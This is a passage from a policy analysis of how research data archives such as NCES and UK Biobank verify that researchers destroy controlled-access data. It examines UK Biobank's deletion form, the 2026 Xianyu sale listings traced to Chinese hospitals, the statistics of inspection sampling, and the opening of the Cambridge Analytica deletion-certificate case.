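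Revocation is also no longer a threat once the licence ends, which is when keeping the data becomes a breach. NCES reserves the right to inspect a site after closing the licence, but nothing in the licence itself extends this right past its end, so a reluctant university might contest an inspection. An institution that wants more NCES data still has good reason to cooperate.

### Finding copies or discouraging people from keeping them

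Inspection can achieve little by finding copies if inspectors visit only a few sites. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 projects close and, as in the earlier example, one in five leaves a copy behind. Inspectors visit one closed project in twenty and find half of the copies at those sites. They go to 50 sites, ten of which have a copy, and find five, so the other 195 copies survive. Even if they found every copy at the sites they visited, 190 would survive.

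The same inspections could still deter researchers from keeping data, even with only a one in 40 chance of discovery. Keeping a copy makes sense only if its value exceeds a fortieth of the loss the researcher would suffer if caught. For an academic, that value may be very small, because NCES must review every paper that uses the data before outsiders see it, including papers finished after close-out. A new study based on data from a closed licence would raise questions, and publishing it without review would be a breach that anyone could notice. Discovery could also make it harder for the university to borrow data in future.

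Penalties, even large ones, do little to deter someone from hiding a copy at home, because the chance that an inspector will find it is close to zero. A company that wanted the data for internal use would also avoid the other main risk of detection, because it wouldn't need to publish.

People who have forgotten about a copy aren't deciding whether to keep it, so the prospect of a visit helps only if it makes them search before they sign, or stops them from scattering copies in the first place. Inspection may well do the most good here, because forgotten copies are so easy to make. Much of the benefit would then come from the security plan, which inspection gives people a reason to take seriously.

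These rules depend on researchers believing that an inspector might come. The government cut staff at IES in early 2025, and on 14 March the American Educational Research Association (AERA, 2025) warned that NCES was about to lose all its restricted-use licences, possibly within a week. AERA asked researchers to contact their members of Congress and to fill in a survey about the NCES data they used. In a lawsuit over the wider cuts, Public Citizen's *First Amended Complaint* challenges eight decisions to end IES programmes.

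It isn't clear whether inspections have continued at the same rate or whether licensing has slowed. Outsiders couldn't measure a drop because there is no public count from before the cuts. A smaller office probably has less time to visit sites or track down missing discs, and researchers who have read the news may already assume they won't be inspected.

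## UK Biobank's destruction form and the missing confirmations

UK Biobank's close-out form is more detailed than NIH's tick-box. The researcher chooses a deletion method for each kind of storage that might have held participants' data. Even so, in June 2026 about 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted the data they downloaded. UK Biobank plans to have outside organisations investigate, although its agreements give it a narrower right to inspect than NCES has.

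### What the agreement requires

Under UK Biobank's *Material Transfer Agreement* (2021), an institution whose permission ends must destroy the data "or otherwise render them inaccessible". The clause doesn't require the institution to tell UK Biobank that it has done so. UK Biobank's *New Applicant MTA* (2022) tightens the wording to "permanently inaccessible" and requires the institution to confirm this in writing. In both versions the duty applies when the agreement expires and when UK Biobank terminates it for a breach, so it covers revocation.

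Allowing institutions to make data inaccessible is sensible. A university may find it impractical to remove one file from a year of backup tapes, but it could destroy the key instead if it had encrypted the file separately.

Both versions let the institution keep two kinds of data that it generated itself. "Results Data" is the data and code behind its findings, and "Other Data" is everything else it generated. This is more generous than the dbGaP and NCES agreements, which both extend the duty to destroy data to derived data. The merged file in the earlier example is an awkward case because it contains UK Biobank's original records as well as the group's own work. UK Biobank keeps its rights in any original data in such a file, so the original records presumably have to be destroyed. A model trained on the records would seem to count as Other Data, in which case the institution could keep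 it.

Contractors face stricter terms than the institutions that hire them. An institution that hires an outside firm to process the data must make the firm delete both the data and anything the firm generated from them, so the firm may have to delete files that the institution is allowed to keep.

The 2021 agreement also requires each institution to keep a register of where it holds UK Biobank data, so that it can remove every copy at the end. If staff updated the register each time they made a copy, the professor closing a project three years later wouldn't have to rely on memory, but the register would still omit the student's laptop unless the student mentioned it.

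Under both versions, UK Biobank may audit an institution only when it reasonably believes that a data security incident "or other serious incident" has occurred, whereas NCES needs no such suspicion. UK Biobank must give reasonable notice, can't audit more than once a year, and pays for the audit unless it finds a serious failing. Its right to audit explicitly continues after the agreement ends, unlike the one in the NCES licence.

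The financial penalty for forgetting a copy is probably small, because the agreement generally caps an institution's liability at the project's access fees. The cap doesn't apply to fraud, sharing the data with unauthorised people or breaches of the data protection clause, so a knowingly false confirmation could cost much more than a mistaken one. UK Biobank can also inform the researcher's funders and bar everyone at the institution from further data indefinitely, which would worry a university with dozens of projects more than the financial penalty.

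### The form, field by field

Researchers fill in the form on UK Biobank's Access Management System (AMS), the website where they apply for data and manage their projects. UK Biobank's *Confirming data destruction in AMS* advises them to first identify every place where the data may have been stored, copied, synchronised, backed up or shared. This includes copies held by collaborators and outside services.

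The first field lists storage locations, with a yes or no for each. The locations include servers, laptops and desktops, email, SharePoint (Microsoft's document-sharing system), virtual machines, cloud storage, mobile devices and removable media such as memory sticks. "Yes" means the data were there at some point, even if someone has since deleted them.

These questions might prompt the professor with eleven copies to ask the student about his laptop and its cloud backup. But she would answer "yes" for servers whether the group had used one or five.

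Each "yes" opens a menu of deletion methods, which UK Biobank's *Closing your project* describes. Deleting a file in the usual way generally leaves its contents on the disk until something else overwrites them. On a Windows server, the researcher therefore deletes the files and then runs a program called Cipher, which overwrites the empty space. The guide gives equivalent commands for Linux and recommends a disk-wiping program for a whole drive.

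For laptops, the guide recommends turning on encryption before wiping, presumably so that any fragments the wipe misses are unreadable. Users of virtual machines should delete the snapshots as well as wiping the virtual disk. IT staff can wipe a phone remotely. For removable media that held sensitive data, the guide recommends physical destruction by shredding, demagnetising or burning.

For email and cloud storage, one method the guide suggests is to set a policy that deletes items "after a set period". The data still exist until that period ends, so a researcher who submits the form before then would be certifying destruction too early, unless they had also emptied the recycle bins and purged the recoverable items by hand, as the guide separately advises.

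The last field is the declaration, which, unlike dbGaP's form, is about what has already happened. A researcher who has answered "no" throughout confirms that the group never downloaded UK Biobank data or stored them in any of the listed locations. Anyone who has answered "yes" at least once must confirm that all the data, including backups and duplicates, "has been securely destroyed". The fuller guide adds that the group must have wiped any hardware before disposing of it and that no data remain "in any unauthorised format".

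If a legal hold or a backup system prevents deletion, the researcher should get advice and not certify anything until someone has dealt with the remaining copies. This is the right instruction, but it can make UK Biobank's records misleading. A careful university whose backups last 12 months might have to wait a year to submit the form, and would look less compliant than a careless one that submitted it the same day.

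Only the lead researcher, or the lead collaborator at a partner institution, can submit the confirmation. The guide recommends working with the IT department, but nobody there signs the confirmation, and UK Biobank has no equivalent of dbGaP's signing official. Under the 2021 agreement, the lead researcher isn't a party to the contract and signs it only to acknowledge having read it. The institution is responsible for the researcher's actions, but nobody else there has to see the confirmation before it is submitted.

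### What UK Biobank could check from its own records

UK Biobank has some information that it could compare with a completed form without visiting anyone.

| What the researcher states | What UK Biobank has on record | What UK Biobank still couldn't tell |
|---|---|---|
| The group never downloaded data | Projects that received downloads | Whether someone got the files from another group |
| The group never used an outside service | Contractors that the institution named in its annual reports | Whether the group used a service without naming it |
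| The group wiped its servers by the chosen method | Nothing | Whether anyone ran the program, or on which machines |
| The group destroyed every backup | Nothing, unless a copy turns up | Whether a backup survives |

The first row is the most useful. UK Biobank must have a fairly good record of downloads before mid-2024, since its Oversight Committee reported that more than 4,000 projects had received them. A project on that record that answered "no" throughout would stand out immediately. Each institution in a project signed its own agreement, so UK Biobank also knows which ones took part and can notice when a partner university hasn't confirmed.

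UK Biobank's records of what people took from the online platform may be worse. The company that runs the platform has supplied logs going back to mid-2024, but the committee warned that they might be incomplete. The committee also thought some institutions might have downloaded participants' data from the platform against the rules, but did not say how many.

UK Biobank has a good way to trace a copy that turns up in public. It gives each participant a different code in each project, so the codes in a leaked file identify the project that received it. It used this method to trace data that sellers offered on a Chinese website in 2026. But tracing a file to a project doesn't prove that the project's destruction form was false. Someone could have leaked the file before the group deleted its own copies, and the group could then have signed the form honestly.

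UK Biobank can use these records to catch some false claims that a group never had the data, but it has almost no way to catch a false claim that a group deleted the data.

### The audit of March 2025

NHS England supplies UK Biobank with hospital, cancer and death records, among others, and lets it pass them on to approved researchers. In return, UK Biobank must make sure those researchers eventually destroy the records and give NHS England "an auditable and documented record of destruction". NHS England carried out a remote audit between 17 and 25 March 2025 and interviewed staff by video.

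The auditors chose 25 recipients at random from a complete list, making sure that the sample included institutions in Britain and abroad, recipients who used only the platform, recipients who had downloaded NHS data, and closed projects. For each recipient, UK Biobank provided the agreement, the application, the latest annual report and, where relevant, confirmation that the recipient had destroyed the data.

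The auditors found most of this in order. UK Biobank had put all 25 through its approval process, and the research matched the permitted purposes. Six recipients hadn't completed their latest annual report, but the auditors accepted UK Biobank's explanation for each. They rated the overall risk as low.

They did find that UK Biobank had breached the contract over destruction. Its procedures for destroying its own copies were adequate, but it didn't require recipients to confirm how they had destroyed the data, provide evidence of the process or identify the specific storage locations. UK Biobank had to draw up a plan to correct this, and NHS England was to check that it had done so.

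The auditors examined documents that UK Biobank already had and didn't search any recipient's computers, so they could have found a missing confirmation but not a false one. Fewer than 25 cases were relevant, because recipients who used only the platform or were still working on their projects had nothing to confirm. The low rating is therefore very weak evidence of how many copies survive.

Today's form requires researchers to choose a deletion method, which addresses the first gap. They must also identify storage locations, but only by type. An answer such as "servers" doesn't identify a specific location, such as a named machine in a named building.

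The form doesn't require researchers to submit evidence of destruction. Under the current guide, they are supposed to keep an internal record of the destruction "for audit purposes", but it stays at the institution, and UK Biobank would see it only if it asked. This makes the form a fairly weak itemised declaration on the scale used earlier. UK Biobank could easily improve it by adding a box for the names of the machines and a button to upload the internal record.

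### About 700 institutions that haven't confirmed

The Oversight Committee reported in June 2026 that about 1,500 institutions had permission to download data before August 2024. It also reported that about 700 institutions had failed to confirm deletion, although their agreements had run out. About 200 institutions had exemptions that let them download data after the 2024 change, typically until the end of 2026. In April 2026, about 1,200 unfinished projects still legitimately held downloaded data.

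Dividing the 700 by the 1,500 wouldn't give a very meaningful rate, because the committee's report doesn't explain how the two groups overlap. *Biobank's assurances get broken yet again*, by the British campaign group medConfidential, does this and concludes that about half of UK Biobank's customers "never confirm deletion". Some of the 1,500 institutions may have only ongoing projects, and so nothing to confirm yet. Leaving them out would raise the rate. But a university with five finished projects might be among the 700 because of a single missing form, so a rate per project could be lower. The 1,200 can't be added to either figure, because it counts projects, and one project may involve several institutions.

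The missing confirmations also don't show that all 700 kept the data. The committee discusses them under the heading "out of contract use", but an institution that hasn't replied isn't necessarily using the data. The lead researcher may have retired or changed email address. The group may have deleted the files years ago without realising that it had to report this. An institution that signed the 2021 agreement could have complied fully with the clause on destruction without writing to UK Biobank. A few may have had permission to download the data but never did so. Some careful institutions may be waiting for their backups to expire before confirming destruction.

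Others have probably left the files in place. A group that has put off filling in a short form may also have put off wiping its servers. The 700 probably hold more surviving copies per institution than those that have confirmed destruction, but nobody has measured the difference.

Institutions that confirmed destruction may still hold copies of the data. In March 2025, NHS England found that UK Biobank did not ask for the methods and locations of destruction. Many institutions probably confirmed before it began asking, so their confirmations are assurances without those details.

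According to UK Biobank's help page on finished projects, it reminds project leads to delete the data when a project reaches its scheduled end and to confirm that they have done so. If they don't, it asks the institution's lead to ensure the data is deleted. With confirmations from 700 institutions outstanding, this evidently didn't work well enough. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute said that recovering and tracking the files would be "an enormous task".

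### Recommendation 6 and what followed

The committee's sixth recommendation was for UK Biobank to remove downloaded datasets from researchers "as far as possible". UK Biobank should get confirmation that institutions had deleted data from completed or terminated projects, and then carry out "a risk-based audit of the results". It should also give researchers incentives to move ongoing projects onto the platform. UK Biobank accepted all nine of the committee's recommendations.

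A risk-based audit concentrates on the places where a problem is most likely or would do the most harm. The committee left the criteria open, but UK Biobank could start with what it knows about which institutions ignored its reminders, which projects had many partners, and which groups have already posted participants' data on GitHub by accident.

The committee stated that the agreement allows such an audit. The 2021 and 2022 versions allow one only if UK Biobank reasonably believes that a serious incident has occurred. UK Biobank could argue that an institution's failure to confirm deletion after repeated reminders is itself a serious incident, which might cover many of the 700. It would be much harder to argue that a serious incident had occurred at an institution that had sent in its form and had never had a breach, so the confirmations UK Biobank already has might be the hardest to check.

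Most institutions would probably cooperate because they want more data. If one refused, the 2021 agreement would require a series of meetings and then mediation before the case could go to court in England, though UK Biobank could seek an urgent injunction. A judgment might have to be enforced in another country. NHS England's sample of 25 included recipients in China, India, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. UK Biobank stopped accepting new projects from Russia after government advice in 2022 but let existing ones continue. Sending an inspector to check how one of those projects ended would be difficult.

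UK Biobank had started contacting institutions before the committee reported. On 28 April 2026, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that UK Biobank was going back to all the institutions about the data they had downloaded, according to Hansard's *UK Biobank Data* (2026). Another peer, Lord Tarassenko, wanted UK Biobank to work with privacy researchers and be "much more proactive" in finding people who weren't complying.

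By 1 July, UK Biobank had stopped accepting requests for new exemptions (*Will we still be able to request an exemption to download data*, UK Biobank, 2026). The change doesn't affect the roughly 200 exemptions it had already granted.

The strongest measure so far is a condition on access. UK Biobank closed its online platform in April after discovering the sale listings. *UKB-RAP*, its notice about reopening the platform in phases from September, limits access to researchers and institutes that have met all their obligations, including deleting data from finished projects. UK Biobank also planned to write to institutional leads to coordinate the confirmations.

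This gives universities a good reason to act. A retired professor may not care about losing access, but her former colleagues do, and the university can send someone to check her old server. NIH's sanctions fall mostly on the investigator and the project team, so they put less pressure on the rest of the institution. However, UK Biobank rewards the confirmation and can't see whether the data was deleted. A university with fifty researchers waiting to get back to work may be tempted to sign before searching for remaining copies. The approach also puts no pressure on institutions that no longer want UK Biobank's data.

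The same notice extends all projects by six months to make up for the closure. If the extension also applied to data researchers had already downloaded, the last deadline would move from April to October 2027.

UK Biobank also said in a procurement notice that it intended to hire "two independent third-party organisations" to report on whether researchers had deleted their data. It had published an earlier notice on 7 August 2026. It planned to award the contracts directly, without an open competition. No results seem to be public yet.

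The value of this work depends on whether the two organisations just collect missing forms, ask for the internal records of destruction, or search the institutions' systems. Only a search could find a copy that a researcher had forgotten to list.

### How much 25 inspections could show

Suppose UK Biobank sends inspectors to 25 institutions, the same number that NHS England sampled on paper, chosen at random from a large group that should have deleted their data. Suppose also that 10% of the group has kept a copy, and that inspectors always find the copy when they visit one of these institutions.

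Each visit has a 90% chance of finding nothing, so the chance that all 25 find nothing is 0.9^25, or about 7%. The inspectors would therefore have about a 93% chance of catching at least one institution.

Real inspectors would miss some copies. If 10% of institutions had kept a copy and inspectors found a kept copy only 30% of the time, each visit would have a 3% chance of success, and the probability of finding at least one kept copy would fall to 53%. In general, if a proportion p of institutions has kept data, an inspection finds a kept copy with probability d, and there are n inspections, the probability of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

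If all 25 inspections found no copies, and inspectors never miss one, UK Biobank could rule out a failure rate above about 11% with 95% confidence. This limit is calculated in the usual way, as the highest failure rate that would still produce 25 clean results at least 5% of the time. The table shows how the limit changes when inspectors miss copies.

| Chance that an inspection finds a kept copy | Chance that 25 inspections catch at least one, if 10% kept data | Highest failure rate that 25 clean inspections leave open |
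|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93% | 11% |
| 50% | 72% | 23% |
| 30% | 53% | 38% |
| 10% | 22% | No limit |

The last row assumes inspections so poor that, even if every institution had kept its data, all 25 would find nothing about 7% of the time. NHS England's review belongs below this row because its auditors read only UK Biobank's files, so they had almost no chance of finding a kept copy.

Lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300 inspections that found no kept copies if an inspection never missed one, and about 1,000 if it found one 30% of the time. That would be a very large programme for a charity. Improving the inspections could be cheaper than adding more. Because the formula depends on p multiplied by d, doubling the chance of finding a copy would lower the limit about as much as doubling the number of inspections.

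Unlike most data holders, UK Biobank gives each project's files participant codes that no other project has, so an inspector could search a university's storage for a few hundred of those codes. This could find a file that someone had renamed or merged with other data, which a search by file name would miss. Encrypted or compressed files would take extra effort to search, and the search would miss any disk that wasn't connected.

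The calculation also assumes a random sample, but Recommendation 6 calls for a risk-based one. Inspecting the 25 riskiest institutions should find more copies, so it is the better approach if the aim is to get rid of them. But the results wouldn't give a reliable failure rate for the other institutions. If the inspectors found copies at ten of the 25, UK Biobank couldn't assume that 40% of all institutions had kept data. If they found none, UK Biobank would still be relying on its own judgement of risk, and a forgotten backup could be at a well-run university that answered every reminder.

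UK Biobank could do both, for example by visiting 50 institutions it was worried about and 50 chosen at random. If inspectors found no kept copies in the random group, and would have found any that existed, the limit would fall to about 6%. If they could detect only 30% of kept copies, the limit would be about 19%. Publishing the number of visits, how the inspectors searched and what they found would let other data holders estimate how far to trust their own forms.

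## UK Biobank data offered for sale in 2026

In April 2026, UK Biobank found people advertising its participants' data on a Chinese website, and it later banned four hospitals from further access. These hospitals lost access because of a breach, unlike most institutions in the backlog of unconfirmed deletions, whose agreements had ended. At two of the hospitals, according to the lead researchers, someone had copied the data and put it up for sale. UK Biobank could stop the hospitals from getting more data, but it relied almost entirely on what they told it to find out what had happened to the copies they already had.

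### An anonymous email

On 14 April, a researcher who asked for anonymity told UK Biobank by email that its data were on sale on Xianyu, Alibaba's marketplace for people selling to one another. According to the UK Biobank Oversight Committee, staff reviewed more than 160 listings from about 100 sellers over the next three days. Most listings offered help with analysis, or summary statistics that anyone can download. Three appeared to offer records of individual participants, and one of these advertised health records for all 500,000 participants.

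By 17 April, UK Biobank had written to three institutions and to Alibaba. It asked the British government for help on 20 April, and Alibaba removed the three listings and set up automatic searches for new ones. Insurance Journal's *UK Health Data Listed for Sale on China’s Alibaba After Breach* (2026) reports that the technology minister, Ian Murray, told MPs about the listings on 23 April.

Taking down a listing on Xianyu doesn't remove the data, because Xianyu doesn't store or deliver files. Some sellers mentioned using Quark Cloud Drive, an Alibaba storage service. A seller whose listing is taken down still has the file and can offer it somewhere else.

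The committee believes nobody bought data through these listings, but its evidence is thin. While investigating, a company working for UK Biobank obtained one set of participants' data connected with a listing, and a hospital contacted the seller in another listing and apparently received a dataset. At least some sellers were evidently willing to hand data over, and UK Biobank couldn't see whether they had already done so before 14 April.

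UK Biobank was also lucky to hear about the listings. It already paid a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but its own checks hadn't flagged any of them. The committee's independent risk expert concluded that without the email, UK Biobank might never have known about the sale.

### Tracing a file to a project

UK Biobank traced the data through its participant codes, which differ from project to project. A screenshot showing a few codes can be enough to identify the project. If the codes are random seven-digit numbers, a project with 500,000 participants uses about one in twenty of the ten million possible codes. A single code would then match about 200 of 4,000 unrelated projects by chance. The expected number of false matches falls to 0.5 with three codes and to about 1/800 with five. Staff can also compare the health values in each row with UK Biobank's own database.

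In the case the committee calls Instance 1, staff posed as buyers and the seller sent them screenshots. The codes in the screenshots belonged to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. In Instance 3, the listing was too vague to trace, so UK Biobank had its contractor obtain an extract, and the codes in it matched a project at Tongji Hospital.

The lead researcher at Second Xiangya said a postgraduate student who wasn't on the project had used a colleague's account to export data from UK Biobank's online platform. The lead researcher at Tongji said a temporary employee had done the same. The codes identify a project, not a person, so they couldn't confirm either explanation. If several institutions work on one project, the codes presumably can't show which of them lost the data.

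The codes may not show which copy leaked. The Second Xiangya project had run for several years, and had both downloaded data under the old rules and used the platform. If both copies carried the same codes, screenshots of them would look the same. UK Biobank believes that all three sets came from the platform. The platform's logs might settle this, but UK Biobank had only started reviewing them when the committee reported in June.

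In Instance 2, the listing included a screenshot with codes from a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, which was working with the China-Japan Union Hospital. The lead researcher in Beijing contacted the seller, looked at the dataset on offer and replied that it wasn't the one the project had received. UK Biobank asked for a copy and found that the dataset had gone to a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital with three other institutions.

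The committee had no clear explanation for the Beijing screenshot. The seller may have had data from both projects, in which case there were two leaks. Or the seller may have had only the Shanghai data and found the screenshot elsewhere, perhaps in someone's training material. The file the Beijing researcher saw may also have been different from the one advertised. UK Biobank apparently got its copy through the Beijing hospital, so a suspect supplied the evidence that the file came from somewhere else. UK Biobank banned the Beijing hospital and its partner but may reconsider when the investigation ends. It had written to the Shanghai institutions, and the committee does not mention a ban on them.

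A fourth case began with another anonymous email, on 25 April. The sender accused MUMDATA, a Chinese company that offers data analysis and training, of using participants' data without permission, and attached a sample dataset. UK Biobank couldn't conclusively link the dataset to a project, but it traced a screenshot in MUMDATA's public training materials to a project at Soochow University.

A careful seller could defeat this method by replacing the codes. UK Biobank might still recognise its participants from the other values in the table, but it could no longer link the table to a project. Tracing a file to its source lets UK Biobank decide whom to ban and whom to question, but it doesn't recover the file. Developers could mark each user's copy of a model's weights in a similar way, but the mark would also only identify the source of a leak.

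### What the institutions said about deletion

| Case | What the institution said about deletion | What UK Biobank could check | What rested on the institution's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance 1: Second Xiangya Hospital | The student had orders to delete all the data, and the lead researcher confirmed deleting the project's own copies | The project that the codes belonged to | Who exported the data, whether the student obeyed, and whether other copies existed |
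| Instance 2: Beijing Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union Hospitals | Nothing that the committee reports | The different projects behind the screenshot and the dataset | How the hospital got the dataset, and whether it was the one on sale |
| Instance 3: Tongji Hospital | Staff had reviewed all locally stored data and inspected every storage device the employee had used, and had found no other UK Biobank data | The project that the codes belonged to | Whether the hospital knew about every device, and how well it searched them |
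| Instance 4: Soochow University | No reply that the committee reports, although UK Biobank had asked for confirmation of deletion | The project behind the screenshot | The university's relationship with MUMDATA |

The committee acknowledged that its account depended heavily on the institutions and their lead researchers, "with limited opportunity for independent verification". This caveat applies to both the deletions and the explanations of how the data got out.

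Second Xiangya's statement about the student is the weaker of its two. A researcher there confirmed that the student "had been required to delete" the data, which doesn't show that the student did so. The student had just tried to sell the data, so they had an obvious reason to keep a copy. The lead researcher's confirmation is more useful because it covers the files the project had downloaded before the rules changed. But it is only a promise, and UK Biobank was already struggling to collect such promises from hundreds of other institutions.

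Tongji did considerably more. If its account is accurate, someone searched devices and could have found a copy the employee had failed to mention. But the hospital was inspecting itself, with its own reputation at stake. It could search only the devices it knew the employee had used, and it might have missed a private cloud account. The search for other data also doesn't show what happened to the exported file or to any copy a buyer received.

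A hospital banned by UK Biobank has little to lose by ignoring UK Biobank's next request for information, unless it hopes to regain access. Second Xiangya has more to lose because it belongs to Central South University, which has its own UK Biobank projects. UK Biobank said it would ask the university for assurance that the hospital had done everything required. The university has good reason to take this request seriously, and it has more power than UK Biobank to have the hospital's servers inspected.

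This would also have been a good time for UK Biobank to use its right to audit after a serious incident, even if an inspection in China would have needed help from the authorities there. The committee doesn't report an audit of any of the hospitals.

UK Biobank has since chosen the two outside firms that will look at deletion more widely, the accountancy firm KPMG and the standards body BSI. Under the procurement notice *Data deletion Inspections* (2026), they are to cover the projects of about 1,000 institutions between them, contacting each institution to "obtain relevant information and evidence" about deletion. The notice's description of the work doesn't mention searching anyone's computers, despite its title.

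### Data posted by accident

The sellers on Xianyu were trying to attract attention, but researchers have accidentally made other copies of UK Biobank data public by posting them with their code. This is easy to do when uploading a whole project folder to GitHub.

Academic Jobs, a higher education careers site, reports that a Guardian investigation in March 2026 found 198 cases since the previous summer in which researchers had accidentally published UK Biobank data. It adds that UK Biobank had sent takedown notices under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that lets copyright owners ask websites to remove material. UK Biobank probably needed to use copyright law because the code-hosting site GitHub hasn't signed its agreement with researchers, so the agreement doesn't require GitHub to delete anything.

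A takedown notice is effective against the copy on the website, but not against copies that other people have already made. Git, the software underlying GitHub, also keeps old versions of files. A researcher who deletes a mistakenly posted table from the current version will leave it in the project's history unless they remove it there too. The committee's list of places where data have appeared includes Software Heritage, an archive meant to preserve public code permanently.

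These cases show that copies surface long after UK Biobank has released the data, often without the researcher realising. They don't prove that 198 groups broke the duty to destroy data, because some of the researchers probably had projects still running and were entitled to have the file, though not to publish it. We don't know how many of the projects had closed, so we can't use the figure to estimate how often groups keep data after close-out.

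A destruction form completed honestly can still be wrong if someone has accidentally posted the data online. Suppose a student uploads a table to GitHub during a project, and neither the student nor the professor remembers it when the project closes. The professor wipes the server, laptops and backups, then confirms that all the data are gone. UK Biobank's daily searches might find the table, but a search of the university's own machines would miss it unless it also covered the student's online accounts.

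The committee's solution is to reduce the number of downloaded files, because a researcher who has only code on their own computer can't publish a participant's records by uploading a project folder.

### Closing the platform

UK Biobank began shutting down its platform at 10:45 am on 23 April, half an hour before it expected the minister's statement, and stopped every analysis that was running. Shortly after noon it emailed 28,582 researchers to tell them. The shutdown completely revoked access to data that had stayed on the platform. UK Biobank still held those files, so it could cut everyone off at once without asking anybody to delete anything.

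The closure also cut off many people who had done nothing wrong. Researchers wrote in about thesis deadlines, conference submissions and paid projects that had stalled. UK Biobank first told them it expected to reopen in early May, which proved far too optimistic.

The platform failed to keep the data in because researchers could still export their results. UK Biobank had finished marking its own files as non-downloadable in August 2024, but no system checked whether a file of results contained participants' records. UK Biobank believes that the people behind the three listings altered the data before exporting them, which the rules banned but the software allowed.

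In March 2026, medConfidential's *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026) had already complained that the platform appeared to have no output checking. UK Biobank, NHS England and the government had agreed in 2025 to keep GP records off the platform until it had such checks. They evidently considered the risk too high for GP records but acceptable for the hospital diagnoses and other health data the platform already held.

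UK Biobank now plans to check results before researchers can download them. In its notice about reopening, it said that researchers wouldn't be able to download any results at first. Staff would then check a limited number of files by hand, and an automated system would take over in early 2027. The committee's more detailed timetable puts the automated decision-making software in place between April and June 2027. Checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff.

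The checks will have to reliably distinguish results from data. The number of rows won't separate them, because a table of genetic results can have more rows than a table of participants. PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*, a commentary from a health policy group, mentions a limit on the size of exported files. This would make it harder to take everything at once, but a table with a diagnosis for each participant could be small. Someone determined could also photograph the screen, although copying half a million records that way would be very slow.

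If the checks work, future projects will hardly need a destruction form, because UK Biobank will shut each project's workspace when the project ends and the researchers will keep only their published tables and code. This is much better than asking 1,000 institutions for evidence that they destroyed their data, but it does not remove the files that people already have.

The Department of Health and Social Care's July 2026 guidance on genomic data pushes other British data holders in the same direction. It also includes advice on judging applications from abroad, which might keep data away from institutions where a deletion would be hard to check. But location is a crude criterion, because researchers in any country can lose control of a file, as the GitHub posts showed. The guidance also covers genomic data, while the sellers UK Biobank traced were mostly offering tables of health information.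 UK Biobank had never allowed downloads of its whole genome sequences.

Reopening has been slow. According to UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?*, the platform could reopen only after outside experts confirmed that it was secure and the public bodies that supply health records gave their approval. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report, says chief executive Rory Collins announced on 22 October that a security firm had confirmed the platform was secure. UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies. University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) invites researchers to a 16 December update on the "staged reopening". It isn't clear whether anyone had regained access by the start of December.

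### The argument over containment

The committee judged that UK Biobank had contained the incident rapidly, because the data didn't include names or other direct identifiers, nobody had confirmed a sale, and it was unlikely that anyone could identify a participant. However, UK Biobank had contained only the advertising. The first and third reasons suggest that a surviving copy would do less harm, but they aren't evidence that no copy survives.

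Its critics think the situation is much worse. "It has all leaked," wrote medConfidential (2026), which said the detailed health records, questionnaires and genetic summaries cost about as much as a pint of beer. It accused the committee of not telling participants this.

According to the committee's report, one seller advertised records for all 500,000 participants, but UK Biobank saw only screenshots with some of the data. The extract from Tongji's project contained a limited set of health measures. The advertisement isn't strong evidence of what the seller had, since it came from someone selling stolen data. Still, the seller may well have had everything, because the project could have exported it, and UK Biobank can't rule this out.

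Luc Rocher's criticism in the Science Media Centre roundup is easier to support. He said that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year", which fits the Guardian's count. He also said that two pieces of information could be enough to identify someone in a leaked file. For example, only one person in the file might match a given date of surgery and month of birth.

UK Biobank responded on the day the Guardian's story appeared. Collins told participants that after 14 years there was no evidence that anyone had been "unwillingly identified". The word "unwillingly" excludes the participant the Guardian had identified, who cooperated with its test. That test shows that at least some people can be identified. The lack of known cases is weak evidence of safety, because someone who looked up a neighbour or an employee in a leaked file would have good reason to keep quiet.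 The committee complained of a "lack of hard evidence" on the risk and recommended outside research.

UK Biobank had also reassured participants about deletion. Its *A message to our participants* (2024) explained that researchers sign an agreement under which data must be "securely stored, processed and deleted after use". This accurately described the contract, but a participant could easily have taken it as a description of what researchers do, which UK Biobank didn't have the evidence to claim.

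By 22 May, 276 participants had asked to withdraw and 158 had confirmed their decision, most of them choosing the option that ends all further use of their data. That is a tiny share of the roughly 425,000 people UK Biobank could contact. Withdrawing won't remove their data from any file that a seller or buyer still has.

UK Biobank reported the breach on 17 April to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, and had answered its follow-up questions by early May. On 29 April, the ICO's criminal investigators contacted UK Biobank about a possible offence by someone other than UK Biobank under section 170 of the Data Protection Act 2018. That section prohibits knowingly or recklessly obtaining or disclosing personal data without the consent of the organisation responsible for them. Unlike the American education law, it also covers keeping such data after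 obtaining them. Prosecuting a student or temporary worker in China would still be very difficult. As of early December 2026, the ICO doesn't appear to have published findings from either enquiry.

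## Facebook, Cambridge Analytica and certified deletion

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, certified to Facebook that it had deleted data on millions of Facebook users. In March 2018, less than a year after the firm's chief executive signed the certificate, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) seized its servers and laptops. Investigators searched the machines and could check the certificate against what was on them. Nobody from outside the Chinese hospitals is known to have searched their computers after they told UK Biobank about their deletions.

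The case resembles controlled access only loosely. Facebook gave data to app developers who accepted its Platform Policy, and until 2014 it didn't review their requests for data in advance. But after the breach, Facebook cut off access and told the people who had the data to destroy it, as an archive does when it revokes permission.

### How Cambridge Analytica got the data

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at Cambridge University, launched a Facebook app in November 2013. Facebook's Platform Policy barred him from selling user data or passing it to anyone who meant to profit from it. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) later filed a complaint against Facebook over what the company had told investors. The SEC (2019) alleges in it that Kogan at first used the app only for his own research.

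At the time, apps could collect data on a user's friends as well as on the user. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop this, but gave existing apps a year to adapt. Kogan applied in May for wider access, which he said was for academic research. Facebook refused the next day because the app didn't need the data to work, according to *Joint investigation of Facebook, Inc. by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada* (2019). But Facebook left the app running, and in June Kogan's new company signed a contract with SCL Elections, a British affiliate of Cambridge Analytica.

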